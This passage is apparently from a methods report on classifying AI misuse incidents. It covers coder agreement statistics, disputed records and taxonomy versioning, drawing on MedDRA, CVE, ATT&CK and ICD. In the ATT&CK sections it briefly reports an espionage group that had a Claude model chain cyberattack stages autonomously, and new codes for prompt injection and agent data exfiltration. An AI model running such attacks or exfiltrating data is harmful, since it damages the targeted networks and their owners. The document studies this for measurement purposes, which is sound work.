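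Researchers have not agreed on what misuse of a medicine means, even though regulators have defined it. *Medicine misuse*, a systematic review, found 71 definitions in 51 publications. Some covered doctors who unintentionally prescribed badly, although MedDRA separates misuse from error mainly by intent.

#### When the report doesn't mention intent

Many reports don't explain why something happened. A report might mention only that a child received a drug approved for adults. The doctor may have made a mistake or prescribed it off-label, or a parent may have misused it. Harrison (2016), in *Preview of New MedDRA Hierarchy for Medication Errors*, explains that the hierarchy then in use separated medication errors from "product use issues", even though some terms, such as "Drug administered to patient of inappropriate age", could belong to either group.

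The revised hierarchy, planned for March 2017, put errors and unexplained issues in one group, and off-label use and intentional misuse in another. A coder who doesn't know the intent can therefore use a neutral term without implying that anyone acted deliberately. However, Harrison notes that an analyst who searches the combined group for true errors will also retrieve cases that may not be errors.

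EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, had already called the neutral terms "vague" and wanted regulators to make clear how much interpretation coders could use. It objected that coders were supposed to code what a report contained without making assumptions, yet some official examples included more detail than reporters often provide.

The international format for drug-safety reports has a separate field where the sender can mark a case as misuse, abuse, off-label use or medication error. Analysts therefore do not have to rely on the MedDRA hierarchy alone to find misuse cases.

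### How CVE handles disputed records

If someone reports a flaw in software and the maker says it is working as intended, CVE can keep the record and mark it "disputed". The CVE Program (2022) gave this example in its first dispute policy, which covered cases where nobody has enough information to prove either side right. Some records have the tag from the day they appear. VulDB's *CNA Rules* page shows that a new version of the policy took effect in July 2025.

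The current rules require a written explanation in every disputed record, and CVE Program members must show both the disputed tag and the explanation when they display the record. VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers, also publishes the objector's reasons. A disputed record differs from a rejected one, which is no longer valid. The CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags* podcast explains that the disputed tag can be temporary or indefinite.

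Under the rules, a numbering authority that still can't decide whether something is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort should assign a number anyway, so that people can identify and discuss the issue. If a consensus later develops, the program must consider updating its rules. A misuse scheme could handle distillation the same way, by numbering the early cases, recording the disagreement and writing a rule once the arguments are clearer.

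Few CVE records are disputed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counted 120 disputed records among the 40,480 numbered for 2025, or about 0.3%. Eighteen records from that year were rejected after a dispute, compared with 82 from 2024. Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that disputing one may be so much trouble that few people try.

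The board's members disagree about how to handle disputes that are never resolved. According to its October 2025 minutes, some wanted a group with varied perspectives to make a final decision. Others thought it more useful to show both views and let users decide what to do in their own circumstances.

In January, the CVE Board (2026) discussed a dispute over whether a reported issue was a vulnerability. The software maker didn't consider it one, but another numbering authority challenged this on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. Board members broadly agreed that documenting such decisions and the reasons for them more clearly would probably prevent similar misunderstandings.

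CVE records are rarely disputed, but a similarly low dispute rate for AI misuse records would probably be weak evidence that they are right. A software maker knows when someone publishes a record about its product and has a reputation to protect. A scammer whom OpenAI bans is unlikely to dispute a "fraud" label, and an innocent user may never learn that her case is in a database.

### Options for AI misuse

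These precedents suggest four devices for a misuse scheme, which would work best together.

#### Neutral descriptions of conduct

A coder could first record what somebody did, using terms that don't imply guilt:

- wrote code to exploit a software flaw
- made a sexual image of an identifiable person without consent
- trained a model on another model's outputs
- identified protesters from video

People who disagree about whether lawful surveillance is misuse could still agree on how many times it happened.

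However, neutral categories may be too broad to be useful. If a provider finds 1,000 accounts that wrote attack code, and 900 of them belong to professional testers, the total shows almost nothing about crime. Harrison describes the same problem on a smaller scale, as a "noisy" search.

Including a case in the scheme only if somebody had a stated reason to suspect misuse would keep out most routine testing. If the scheme also recorded intent separately, analysts could filter the remaining cases by intent.

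#### A separate field for intent

The field could have three values: harmful, not harmful and undetermined. A coder who chose "harmful" or "not harmful" would add a confidence level and the evidence for it. For "Date Bait", the entry would be "harmful, high confidence", because the scammers' reports estimated how much money they could take from each target. For the user who wanted to break into a web server, it might be "harmful, low confidence" if he had named a target but hadn't shown that he had permission.

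This would extend the "known" and "potential" markers suggested earlier for all seven facets. Intent needs more detail because it determines whether a case is misuse. The aim facet records what the person wanted, such as money, but a tester and a thief might both want to get into the same server.

Coders can't observe intent directly, which makes it hard to distinguish criminals who claim to be researchers from real researchers, who sometimes behave like criminals. A label such as "moderate confidence" can make a guess about intent look like a measurement.

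Coders already judge intent whenever they call an incident misuse. Recording intent in a separate field makes that judgment visible and lets a reviewer check the reasons. The scheme could set minimum evidence for each level of confidence. A user's claim to be a tester would count for little by itself, while confirmation from the server's owner would justify "not harmful, high confidence". A coder with no evidence either way would have to enter "undetermined".

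#### Recorded dissent

The people involved, or another organization that has coded the same case, could add a signed objection that gives reasons. CVE's "disputed" tag applies to a whole record, but in a misuse scheme it should apply to a single facet. A government might accept that its police identified protesters from video and object only to the harm code, leaving the rest of the record undisputed.

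Governments and large companies have lawyers, so they would use the right to have a record tagged as disputed far more often than victims or banned users would. They might dispute every embarrassing record, and readers could come to take the tag to mean that a case was doubtful when it meant only that a powerful party had objected.

Requiring evidence as well as reasons for each objection would discourage some of this. The original code should also stay in force during a dispute, so that an objection alone can't remove a case from the total. Analysts could publish totals with and without disputed cases. These measures wouldn't make access equal, so the scheme should also accept objections from people acting on behalf of victims or banned users. Whoever runs the scheme would still need to decide some disputes.

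#### An "undetermined" code

A coder who doesn't know whether a caller cloned a voice or imitated it should be able to enter "undetermined" for AI use. CVE similarly lets a product's status stay "unknown" permanently if, for example, someone suspects that a flaw affects it but nobody has investigated. The rules are stricter about the type of flaw, which a numbering authority may leave out only if it can't determine the type when it publishes the record. It must add the type once there is enough information.

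Coders may use the code to avoid difficult decisions, and providers may use it to avoid embarrassing ones. It could also cover a large share of cases, since misuse and harm by design were impossible to tell apart in about a quarter of Hoffmann's sample.

A scheme could limit this by requiring a reason, such as "not investigated", "evidence inconclusive" or "evidence withheld", and a review date. Forcing coders to guess would be worse, because nobody could later tell the guesses from the findings.

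Analysts can still calculate a range for the share of deliberate cases when some are undetermined. Suppose a database has 100 suspected cases, of which coders judge 60 deliberate and 15 not deliberate, and leave 25 undetermined. The true share of deliberate cases is then between 60% and 85%, if the other judgments are correct. Dropping the undetermined cases would give 60 out of 75, or 80%, but that figure assumes that the unclear cases resemble the clear ones. They may not, because careful criminals leave less evidence of their intent.

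## Whether different coders reach the same answer

Coders cannot confirm what a stranger intended, but a scheme's designers can at least check whether a second coder, working alone from the same material, gives the same answers. If coders often disagree, a difference between two companies' fraud totals may reflect their staff's coding habits more than the amount of fraud.

### Three measures of agreement

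Raw agreement is the percentage of cases to which two coders assign the same category. It is easy to understand, but it can look high simply because almost every case belongs to one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

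Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each one is misuse. The table shows the results when misuse is rare in the sample and when it is common.

| | Misuse is rare | Misuse is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark misuse | 2 | 45 |
| Both mark not misuse | 88 | 45 |
| Only the first coder marks misuse | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second coder marks misuse | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
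| Chance agreement | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

In the rare case, each coder marks seven incidents as misuse and 93 as not. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both choose "misuse" 0.5% of the time (0.07 × 0.07) and both choose "not misuse" 86.5% of the time (0.93 × 0.93), so they would agree on about 87% of incidents. Their actual agreement of 90% is only slightly higher. Both coders would also report seven misuse incidents, so their totals would match even though only two incidents appear on both lists.

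Kappa can be low even when coders almost always agree. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents. On one yes-or-no field, its two coders agreed 98.98% of the time, yet kappa was about zero because nearly every source had the same answer. Reports that include kappa should therefore include raw agreement too.

For ordered categories such as severity levels, analysts often use a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. The choice of weights can change the result a lot. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. The same scores gave a kappa of 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with one common set of weights and 0.74 with another. Because there were only seven items, one more matching score would have raised the last figure to 0.87.

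Cohen's kappa compares two coders. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, works with any number of coders and with missing answers. Alpha suits a shared scheme better because one case might have codes from OpenAI and a public database, and the next from three banks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used alpha because its 16 volunteers coded items in changing pairs. But alpha can't be calculated for a category that nobody uses. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of harms from AI companions, could not calculate it for 13 of its 49 codes because it found no instances of them.

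Krippendorff's usual advice is to draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80.

### Results for AI incidents

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and gave each one a main "failure mode", such as malicious use or a privacy leak. Two people independently coded a random sample of 150 before discussing them. Their agreement was acceptable for types of harm, but for failure modes it only just reached Krippendorff's minimum. It was lower still for a flag marking incidents in which harm was plausible but unconfirmed.

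The difference between improper and malicious use, which is close to the boundary of misuse itself, was among the distinctions the coders found hardest. They put 228 incidents under malicious use and 69 under other kinds of misuse or abuse, such as use outside a system's intended scope. If they had classified all 69 as malicious, the malicious count would have risen by 30%, but the combined total would have stayed at 297. This is one more reason to keep easily confused terms under the same parent.

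Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tested something close to a coder's first decision, whether an incident belongs in a count. Their raters checked incidents against two questions, one about injuries involving self-driving vehicles and one about AI chatbots. An incident counted only if it involved both the right subject and the right kind of event. For the vehicles, the raters agreed less on the combined answer than on either part (kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.67 and 0.80). Coders could also agree less on a count that combines facets, such as a count of romance scams that took money.

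Coders do better when the question is technical or concrete, such as which of four root causes explains a breakdown of an AI service (*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, 2025) or which work tasks an AI system was involved in (*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, 2026). *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), on failures that AI developers' tests did not catch, reports perfect agreement between its author and an outside engineer, but they compared only 20 incidents. Two coders who disagreed about 14% of such cases in the long run would still agree on all 20 about one time in 20.

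The table adds a pilot study that MIT ran for its incident tracker. All the figures compare coders before they discussed their answers.

| Study | Sample | Coders | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 child-related incidents | 2 | Harm category | Alpha 0.73 |
| | | | Failure mode, including malicious use | Alpha 0.67 |
| | | | Plausible but unconfirmed harm | Kappa 0.58 |
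| MIT | 10 incidents of all kinds | 2 | Severity of ten types of harm | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| | | | Risk level under the EU AI Act | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Incidents for two questions | 3 and 4 | Whether the incident counts | Average kappa 0.56 and 0.68 |
| *The Quiet Path* | 100 workplace incidents | 2 | Tasks involving AI | Kappa 0.89 |
| *Enhancing reliability* | 31 service breakdowns | 5 engineers, with each case labeled twice | Root cause | Kappa 0.89 |
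| *Evaluation Blindness* | 20 AI failures | 2 | Type of failure | Kappa 1.00 |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the studies used different categories and samples. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because an engineer can look up why a server failed, while somebody reading a news story has to judge how bad a harm was or what a stranger wanted. None of the figures measures agreement on malicious intent alone. Jiao and colleagues' 0.67 covers every failure mode, so agreement on malicious use could be higher or lower.

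Coders can also agree on categories but disagree about what to count. Truong-Le and colleagues' two coders recorded 280 and 251 attacks from the same sources, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on both lists. The coders chose the same class for 79% of the shared attacks, with a respectable kappa of 0.75, but these figures exclude the 203 attacks that only one coder recorded.

### How the MIT tracker classifies incidents

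The AI Incident Tracker has a language model do the work that CSET's coders once did by hand. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the original version handled each incident:

1. The tool sent the AI Incident Database's reports on the incident to a Claude Sonnet model, which summarized them and listed the harms by type.
2. In the same response, the model assigned labels from MIT's causal and domain taxonomies.
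3. A second request asked the model to rate the severity of each harm. It contained only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.
4. The tool stored every label with a short justification, and rated its confidence according to whether the reports contained enough information.

The justifications help a reviewer find where a label went wrong. Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents might have severity ratings one or two points away from a human's. Some were much further off, partly because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent.

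According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page, a company called Arcola AI now runs the tracker's classifier, which rates 13 types of harm, up from ten, on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". One of the three new types is child sexual exploitation and abuse, which previously had no specific category.

MIT says that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The pilot study of June 2026 offers some support. Two reviewers classified ten incidents separately and then settled on consensus labels, and MIT compared the classifications of eight language models with those labels. Several models agreed with the labels at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other on severity, the causal taxonomy and the seven broad domains.

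That standard is easy to meet for severity, where the reviewers' own kappa was only 0.31. The comparison also favors the models, because MIT compared them with labels that two people had discussed and corrected, but compared each reviewer with another reviewer's uncorrected first attempt. Mengesha and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating a model as one more rater. An older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still agreed with the humans slightly more than they agreed with one another on which incidents to count (0.69 against 0.56 for vehicles, and 0.81 against 0.68 for chatbots). It was worse than the humans at recognizing whether a vehicle incident involved the right kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check, because it covered one model, one run and very few raters.

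The pilot provides little evidence about whether coders agree on misuse incidents. MIT chose only two of the ten incidents from the "malicious actors" domain, and it combined intent, entity and timing in a single score. Since almost all incidents in the database arise after the system's release, easy agreement on timing could hide disagreement about intent.

MIT also improved its instructions using ten incidents and then measured the result on the same ten. *The Quiet Path* did the same with 100 incidents, on which the kappa between its model and the researchers rose from 0.76 to 0.97. Some of that gain may be real, but revised instructions can fit the quirks of a sample. Only a test on new incidents would show how much of the gain remains.

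In November 2026, MIT's website still listed the article supporting its claim as "forthcoming". MIT has announced a larger study and plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks. Until those results appear, outsiders can't judge how well the classifier handles the three new types of harm, or how often it mistakes an accident for misuse.

MIT's *incident timeline* nevertheless uses the labels to report that the shares of intentional incidents and of fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025. MIT calls such patterns indicative. An error rate that stayed the same every year might not change the direction of the trend, but nobody has published error rates by year. Analysts can correct published figures for classifier error only if someone has measured it.

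### When everyone uses the same model

Agreement between coders is useful evidence because two people working separately are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. Two organizations that use the same model to classify incidents lose this check. Suppose 20 of 100 incidents are misuse, and the model misses eight because the news reports don't mention a motive. Both organizations would count 12, and their kappa would be 1 even though both totals were 40% too low. If two people each missed eight at random, they would disagree on about ten incidents, which would prompt someone to look again.

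The main public databases used different models in early 2025. MIT's tracker used Claude, while the OECD's monitor used OpenAI's o3-mini to fill in details such as harm type and severity, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. If the OECD's software classified some articles about an event as incidents and others as hazards, the event took the more common label. This safeguard corrects occasional errors, but not an error that the model makes about every article.

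Using models from several companies should help, but it may help less than expected because a vague definition can mislead all of them. In MIT's pilot, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than would be expected by chance on the EU AI Act's risk levels. Those four came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This doesn't prove that they made the same mistakes, but MIT found that the models had trouble telling the definitions apart and that clearer instructions reduced the errors.

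#### Changes nobody announces

Mylius wrote that his tool used "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet. With a setting like that, a new release from Anthropic could change how the tracker labels fraud overnight, even though nobody had edited the taxonomy. A reader of the yearly totals would see a rise or fall without knowing that the model had changed.

Even the same model can rate an incident differently from one run to the next. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, and the share of ratings that stayed the same ranged from 69% to 94% across models.

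An organization can prevent silent changes by naming an exact model version in its software and recording that version with every label, as Mengesha and colleagues' tool does. Before switching models, it should run the old and new ones on the same incidents and publish the differences. Companies eventually retire their models, so the named version may stop working. Models with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K2.5, one of the two strongest in MIT's pilot, avoid this problem.

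MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model. That would keep the tracker's figures consistent with one another but change numbers people have already cited.

### How drug-safety coders handle disagreement

Drug-safety staff have used MedDRA since 1999, yet researchers have rarely tested whether they use it consistently. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, searched three medical databases and found only one study that compared coders. In that study, by Toneatti and others, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 adverse events. They chose different preferred terms for 32 events (12%). They differed on only about 5% higher in the MedDRA hierarchy, because many of the conflicting terms were related.

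Because MedDRA has so many terms, two coders would almost never agree by chance, and 88% raw agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of nearly 0.88. That is better than most results for AI incidents. Despite this agreement, a medical committee judged 13% of the events inaccurately coded. Even among events that the coders had found easy, about 8% of the codes were wrong.

Some of the variation between coders comes from the terminology. Schroll and colleagues note that coders could record insomnia under any of 11 preferred terms. Drug companies and regulators use four main methods to reduce this variation, and each would work somewhat differently for AI misuse incidents.

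**Term selection rules.** MedDRA's manual for coders, which was already 45 pages long in 2012, gives rules for doubtful cases. If a report says that a patient "cut her own wrist", the coder should enter a self-inflicted laceration, and enter a suicide attempt only if the report clearly says that suicide was the purpose. Two coders who follow the rule will agree, but Schroll and colleagues object that the rule also makes suicide attempts much harder to find in trial data.

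A misuse scheme would face the same trade-off. If coders could record harmful intent only when the user had admitted it, they would agree very consistently, but the totals would omit most fraud. Recording conduct and intent separately, with "undetermined" as an option for intent, would at least let an analyst retrieve the cases where nobody stated a motive.

The manual is so long that a doctor can no longer code without special training. *Enhancing reliability* shows how people could be trained to code AI incidents. Two people labeled about a fifth of the incidents using draft rules, resolved their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then used the new rules to label the whole set, about 31 incidents each.

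Software can match a reporter's exact words to MedDRA's lowest level terms and pass anything it doesn't recognize to a person. A misuse scheme could do this for methods, for example by linking "dating fraud" to "romance scam". Automatic matching wouldn't work for intent, because reports often leave it out.

One team can review the coding centrally, either by recoding everybody's data or by checking a sample of it. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* covers trials of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, that had recorded side effects in many different formats. To combine the trials, the researchers converted all the data to a single MedDRA-based dictionary.

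Reviewers tend to report higher agreement than independent coders do. In *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information*, an expert judged that 97% of 3,234 MedDRA codes for patients' own descriptions were appropriate. The expert could see the existing code, and accepting a reasonable code is easier than choosing the same one from thousands. The reviewers also set aside 95 entries they couldn't assess. For some, the coder had relied on a clarification from the patient, such as where a "loss of blood" came from. Outsiders who review a provider's misuse codes without seeing the conversations would constantly lack this kind of context.

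Review is most valuable when the coder has a stake in the answer. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, suicidal tendencies appeared in the results as "emotional lability", "aggression" or worsening depression, and the drug at first seemed well tolerated. The US Food and Drug Administration and independent experts later uncovered the miscoding, which Schroll and colleagues think was deliberate. An AI company that classifies misuse of its own model may also prefer the milder of two plausible terms.

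### A test before release

The organization that drafts a misuse scheme should test it with people who did not help write it. The sizes and thresholds below are proposals based on the studies above.

1. Collect 300 incidents. Choose half at random from several sources, and the other half to cover rare categories and borderline cases such as hijacked agents. Include accidents, so that coders have to decide what to leave out.
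2. Recruit at least three coders from different kinds of organization, such as a provider, a public database and a bank. Train them only with the manual that everyone else will get.
3. For part of the sample, hand the coders a pile of unsorted reports and ask how many incidents there are. Measure how far their lists overlap before comparing any categories.
4. Have them code every facet separately, without discussion.
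5. For each facet, publish raw agreement, alpha with its margin of error, and the number of times coders agreed and disagreed on each rare category. Report the random half on its own, because it best predicts how the scheme will perform in ordinary use.

The sample has to be this large because small samples give imprecise estimates of agreement. Suppose two coders agree on 86% of incidents and would agree on 30% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.80. The margin of error is about plus or minus 0.3 with ten incidents and 0.08 with 150. If each incident took a coder 15 minutes, three coders would need 225 hours in total, which is a reasonable amount of work for an organization that expects governments and companies to rely on the result.

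Krippendorff's thresholds could then decide what happens to each facet:

| Alpha | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.80 or above | Publish counts |
| 0.67 to 0.80 | Publish counts marked as provisional |
| Below 0.67 | Rewrite the definitions or merge categories, and publish no counts yet |

Judging by Jiao and colleagues' results, harm would probably pass as provisional, and intent could well fail the first time. Designers might be tempted to fix this with a rigid rule like MedDRA's rule on suicide, which could increase agreement without improving accuracy. The sample should therefore include some cases in which a court later established what the person intended. Coders would see only the earlier reports, and their answers would be checked against the court's findings.

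Staff at providers should also code some of their own company's cases, and outsiders should code the same cases from the same evidence. If the staff regularly choose milder terms, the scheme needs outside review from the start.

Any language model that will assign codes should be tested in the same way as the human coders, on incidents that nobody used to write its instructions. The test should be run several times, and the model version should be recorded. If people or models fail, they should be retested on new incidents, because coders who have argued over the old ones will remember the answers they agreed on.

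## Changing the scheme without losing comparability

A scheme that passes its test will still go out of date, because people will find ways of misusing AI that its designers didn't foresee. If the designers never revise it, coders will have to file new conduct under old headings or "other", but if they revise it often, it will be hard to tell, for example, whether fraud rose or its definition widened. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. In their example, a taxonomy of AI methods drawn up before transformers (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) would now put most incidents under "other".

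### Three kinds of drift

Suppose a database's fraud total rises from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year. Fraud may have increased, but three kinds of drift can also change the total.

When a new kind of misuse appears, coders usually put it in the nearest existing category, which then covers a wider range of cases. If scammers used an AI agent to run an entire romance scam, coders would still enter "romance scam", and the total would combine these cases with ones where scammers only used a chatbot to polish their messages.

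A category's meaning can change while attackers' behavior stays the same. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attackers' methods, groups techniques under broad goals called tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026) reports that version 19, released that month, split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The old code, TA0005, now covers only Stealth, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains. An analyst who compared TA0005 counts from March and May could therefore see a fall even if attackers had done the same things in both months.

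Finally, the coders or the detection tools may change. MIT's incident tracker, for example, automatically used the newest Claude model, so its coder could change whenever a new model was released. Similarly, a provider that improves its fraud detector will find more fraud even if the categories and the scammers stay the same.

A new kind of misuse needs a new code, and when a code's meaning changes, the scheme needs a way to convert old counts into new ones. Neither step keeps counts comparable when a detector changes, so the provider has to run the old and new detectors on the same accounts and compare what they find.

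### A perfect fit that missed the main point

A study by Anthropic shows how new conduct can go unnoticed in a well-kept catalog. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a year of cyber misuse, using the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic counted as cases. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. This gave 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics, and every observation fitted an existing category.

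They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that a missing part would not reduce the whole score to zero. Someone who built working malware but had no known victim, for example, could still score well above zero. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

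Across all 832 accounts, the number of ATT&CK techniques used was only weakly correlated with risk (r = 0.27). An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more techniques.

GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had codes for the stages but none for an AI that ran them autonomously.

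The techniques also changed less over the year than the risk scores did. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common ones barely changed. Over the same period, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. Anthropic designed the score and calculated it partly from its own classifiers, so the size of the rise is hard for outsiders to check.

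### Why a low "other" share proves little

The 13,873 matches out of 13,873 don't show that ATT&CK was complete, because the method made a perfect fit likely. The sample left out accounts with too little detail to map. The next step looked for techniques in the summaries, so anything that wasn't a technique, such as whether a person or an AI chose the next move, was unlikely to show up as unmatched.

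The fit would probably have been close even without these choices. An AI that breaks into a network does many of the same things as a human intruder, and ATT&CK already had codes for them. GTG-1002 was new in how it combined these actions, and a coder can't record that combination by labeling the actions one at a time.

The same could happen with fraud. If an AI agent had run "Date Bait" from the first ad to the last payment, coders could still have entered a romance scam, male victims and a financial loss. The "other" share would have been zero, but the record would have left out the most important fact about the case, that an AI agent ran the whole scam.

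A high share of incidents coded "other" suggests that the scheme needs new codes, but a low share shows only that coders found a code for each incident. A better check would be whether the codes for the year's most serious incidents distinguish them from ordinary ones. The codes for GTG-1002 would not have done so. Coders could also write one line about anything important that no code captured, and someone could read these notes before each revision.

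Coders should also be able to mark a case as outside a taxonomy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of 487 records about AI agents, including attacks, accidents and research demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues mapped the records to a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance. The list covers only software agents, but the registry also includes physical machines, so they marked 36 records "out of scope" and gave each of the other 451 at least one code.

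The mark shows that somebody considered those 36 records rather than skipping them. If OWASP widened its list, the curators would know which records to recheck. They also keep a version number for the mapping and never reassign a record's identifier.

Still, 451 out of 451 is the same kind of perfect score as Anthropic's. Written rules supplied some of the codes, so the figure shows that every record got a code but doesn't measure how well the codes fit. Kumar and colleagues label the codes that the rules added later and don't present them as independent human judgments. A misuse scheme should do the same whenever software adds codes to old records.

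### Has ATT&CK caught up?

Guru and colleagues proposed new categories that would cut across the existing ones and record autonomous behavior. In June 2026 they were discussing changes with MITRE.

By then, their figures were already one version behind. They had found Defense Evasion in 84.4% of accounts, more than any other tactic, but MITRE had split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment five weeks before they published. Their figures for individual techniques help a little. 64.7% of accounts used a technique for disguising files, which is now under Stealth, and 54.9% used one for impairing defenses, most of which is now under Defense Impairment. Readers can't calculate the new totals from these figures, because many accounts used both techniques and each tactic includes others. Anthropic could calculate them from its records for each account.

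Version 19 also added entries that mention AI. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, lists one for querying public AI services and another for generating content, with or without AI. Both treat AI as an aid to the attacker rather than as the operator.

Version 20 followed on October 13, 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions to the main catalog, including two for prompt injection. In *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, the Japanese security journalist 三村 (2026) also mentions an addition for AI agents that carry data out of a network.

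That last code comes closest to what Anthropic asked for, but it covers only one stage of an attack. None of the named additions records that an AI ran the whole operation, so the gap seems to have narrowed but not closed. MITRE can describe such an operation in a campaign record, but an analyst can't easily count cases that are identified only in prose.

### How MedDRA and CWE retire terms

MedDRA changes in small steps, mostly at its users' request. A drug company that can't find a suitable term can request one, and the organization that maintains MedDRA decides whether to add it. New versions come out every March and September. The March version can change any level of the hierarchy, while the September version normally changes only the two lowest levels. The broader groups used in many statistics therefore stay fairly stable for a year at a time.

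The maintainers don't delete terms. If a lowest level term is vague, outdated or misspelled, they mark it "non-current". Coders shouldn't use it for new reports, but the term keeps its code and its link to a preferred term, so a search still finds the old reports coded with it.

Counts can still change because the maintainers sometimes demote a preferred term and place it under another one. When an analyst loads the new version, reports coded years ago count toward a different total, even though nobody has edited them. Analysts therefore need to state which version they used.

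MedDRA's guidance describes four ways to treat existing data, each of which takes more work than the one before:

1. Use the new version for new reports and leave the old codes alone.
2. Also recode old reports whose terms have become non-current.
3. Also recode reports whose original wording directly matches a new term.
4. Also recode reports for which a new term is more accurate.

Each organization may choose among the options, but it should document its choice. If one company picks the first option and another the fourth, they can code identical reports differently.

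Recoding also requires the reporter's original words, which drug-safety databases keep. A misuse scheme should likewise store a short description of the conduct alongside the codes. Otherwise, nobody could recode a case once the provider has deleted the conversations.

Language models make recoding much less work. One of Mylius's two main reasons for automating incident classification was to apply new taxonomies to cases that people had classified under older ones. But a model can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. A news story from 2023 may not specify whether a person or an AI agent ran a scam, because the reporter had no reason to ask. The model should enter "unknown" for such stories, because entering "person" for all of them would make a later rise in agent-run scams look steeper than it was.

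CWE also keeps its old numbers. When MITRE deprecates a weakness, it adds "DEPRECATED" to the title and usually directs readers to a replacement. For example, CWE once had separate entries for sensitive information in server logs and in debug logs. MITRE deprecated both as too narrow and now directs readers to CWE-532, a general entry on log files. A CVE record that cites one of the old entries keeps citing it until someone edits the record. In MedDRA, by contrast, the hierarchy would automatically include the old reports in the right total.

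ATT&CK's labels are more informative. MITRE marks an entry "revoked" if another entry replaces it and "deprecated" if nothing does. Version 19 revoked nine entries for industrial control systems and named a successor for each, so software could update the old codes. Keeping old entries also lets MITRE restore them, as it did in version 20 with an entry for mobile devices that had last appeared in version 11.

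Naming a successor works when the maintainers rename or merge categories. It doesn't work when they split one, because the old code alone doesn't determine which new category a case belongs to. For example, Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes how the security company's software flags customers' rules that still use the old Defense Evasion category or certain retired techniques, so that a person can remap them.

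Doing this for every incident in a large database would be slow, but an analyst who needs only yearly totals can convert them with a ratio.

### The comparability ratio

Health statisticians had this problem when they changed the way they classify causes of death. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) gives each cause a code. The United States switched from the ninth revision, ICD-9, to the tenth, ICD-10, for deaths in 1999. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics took death records from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded the same records again under ICD-10. It then calculated a ratio for each cause:

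comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

A ratio of 1 means the switch had no net effect on the total. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was about 0.70, largely because the new rules more often treated pneumonia as the result of another illness and assigned the death to that illness. For Alzheimer's disease it was about 1.55. The table converts the 1998 figures with these ratios before comparing them with 1999. All counts are rounded.

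| | Influenza and pneumonia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 1998, under ICD-9 | 91,900 | 22,700 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.698 | 1.554 |
| Deaths in 1998, in ICD-10 terms | 64,100 | 35,300 |
| Deaths in 1999, under ICD-10 | 63,700 | 44,500 |
| Change without the ratio | Down 31% | Up 96% |
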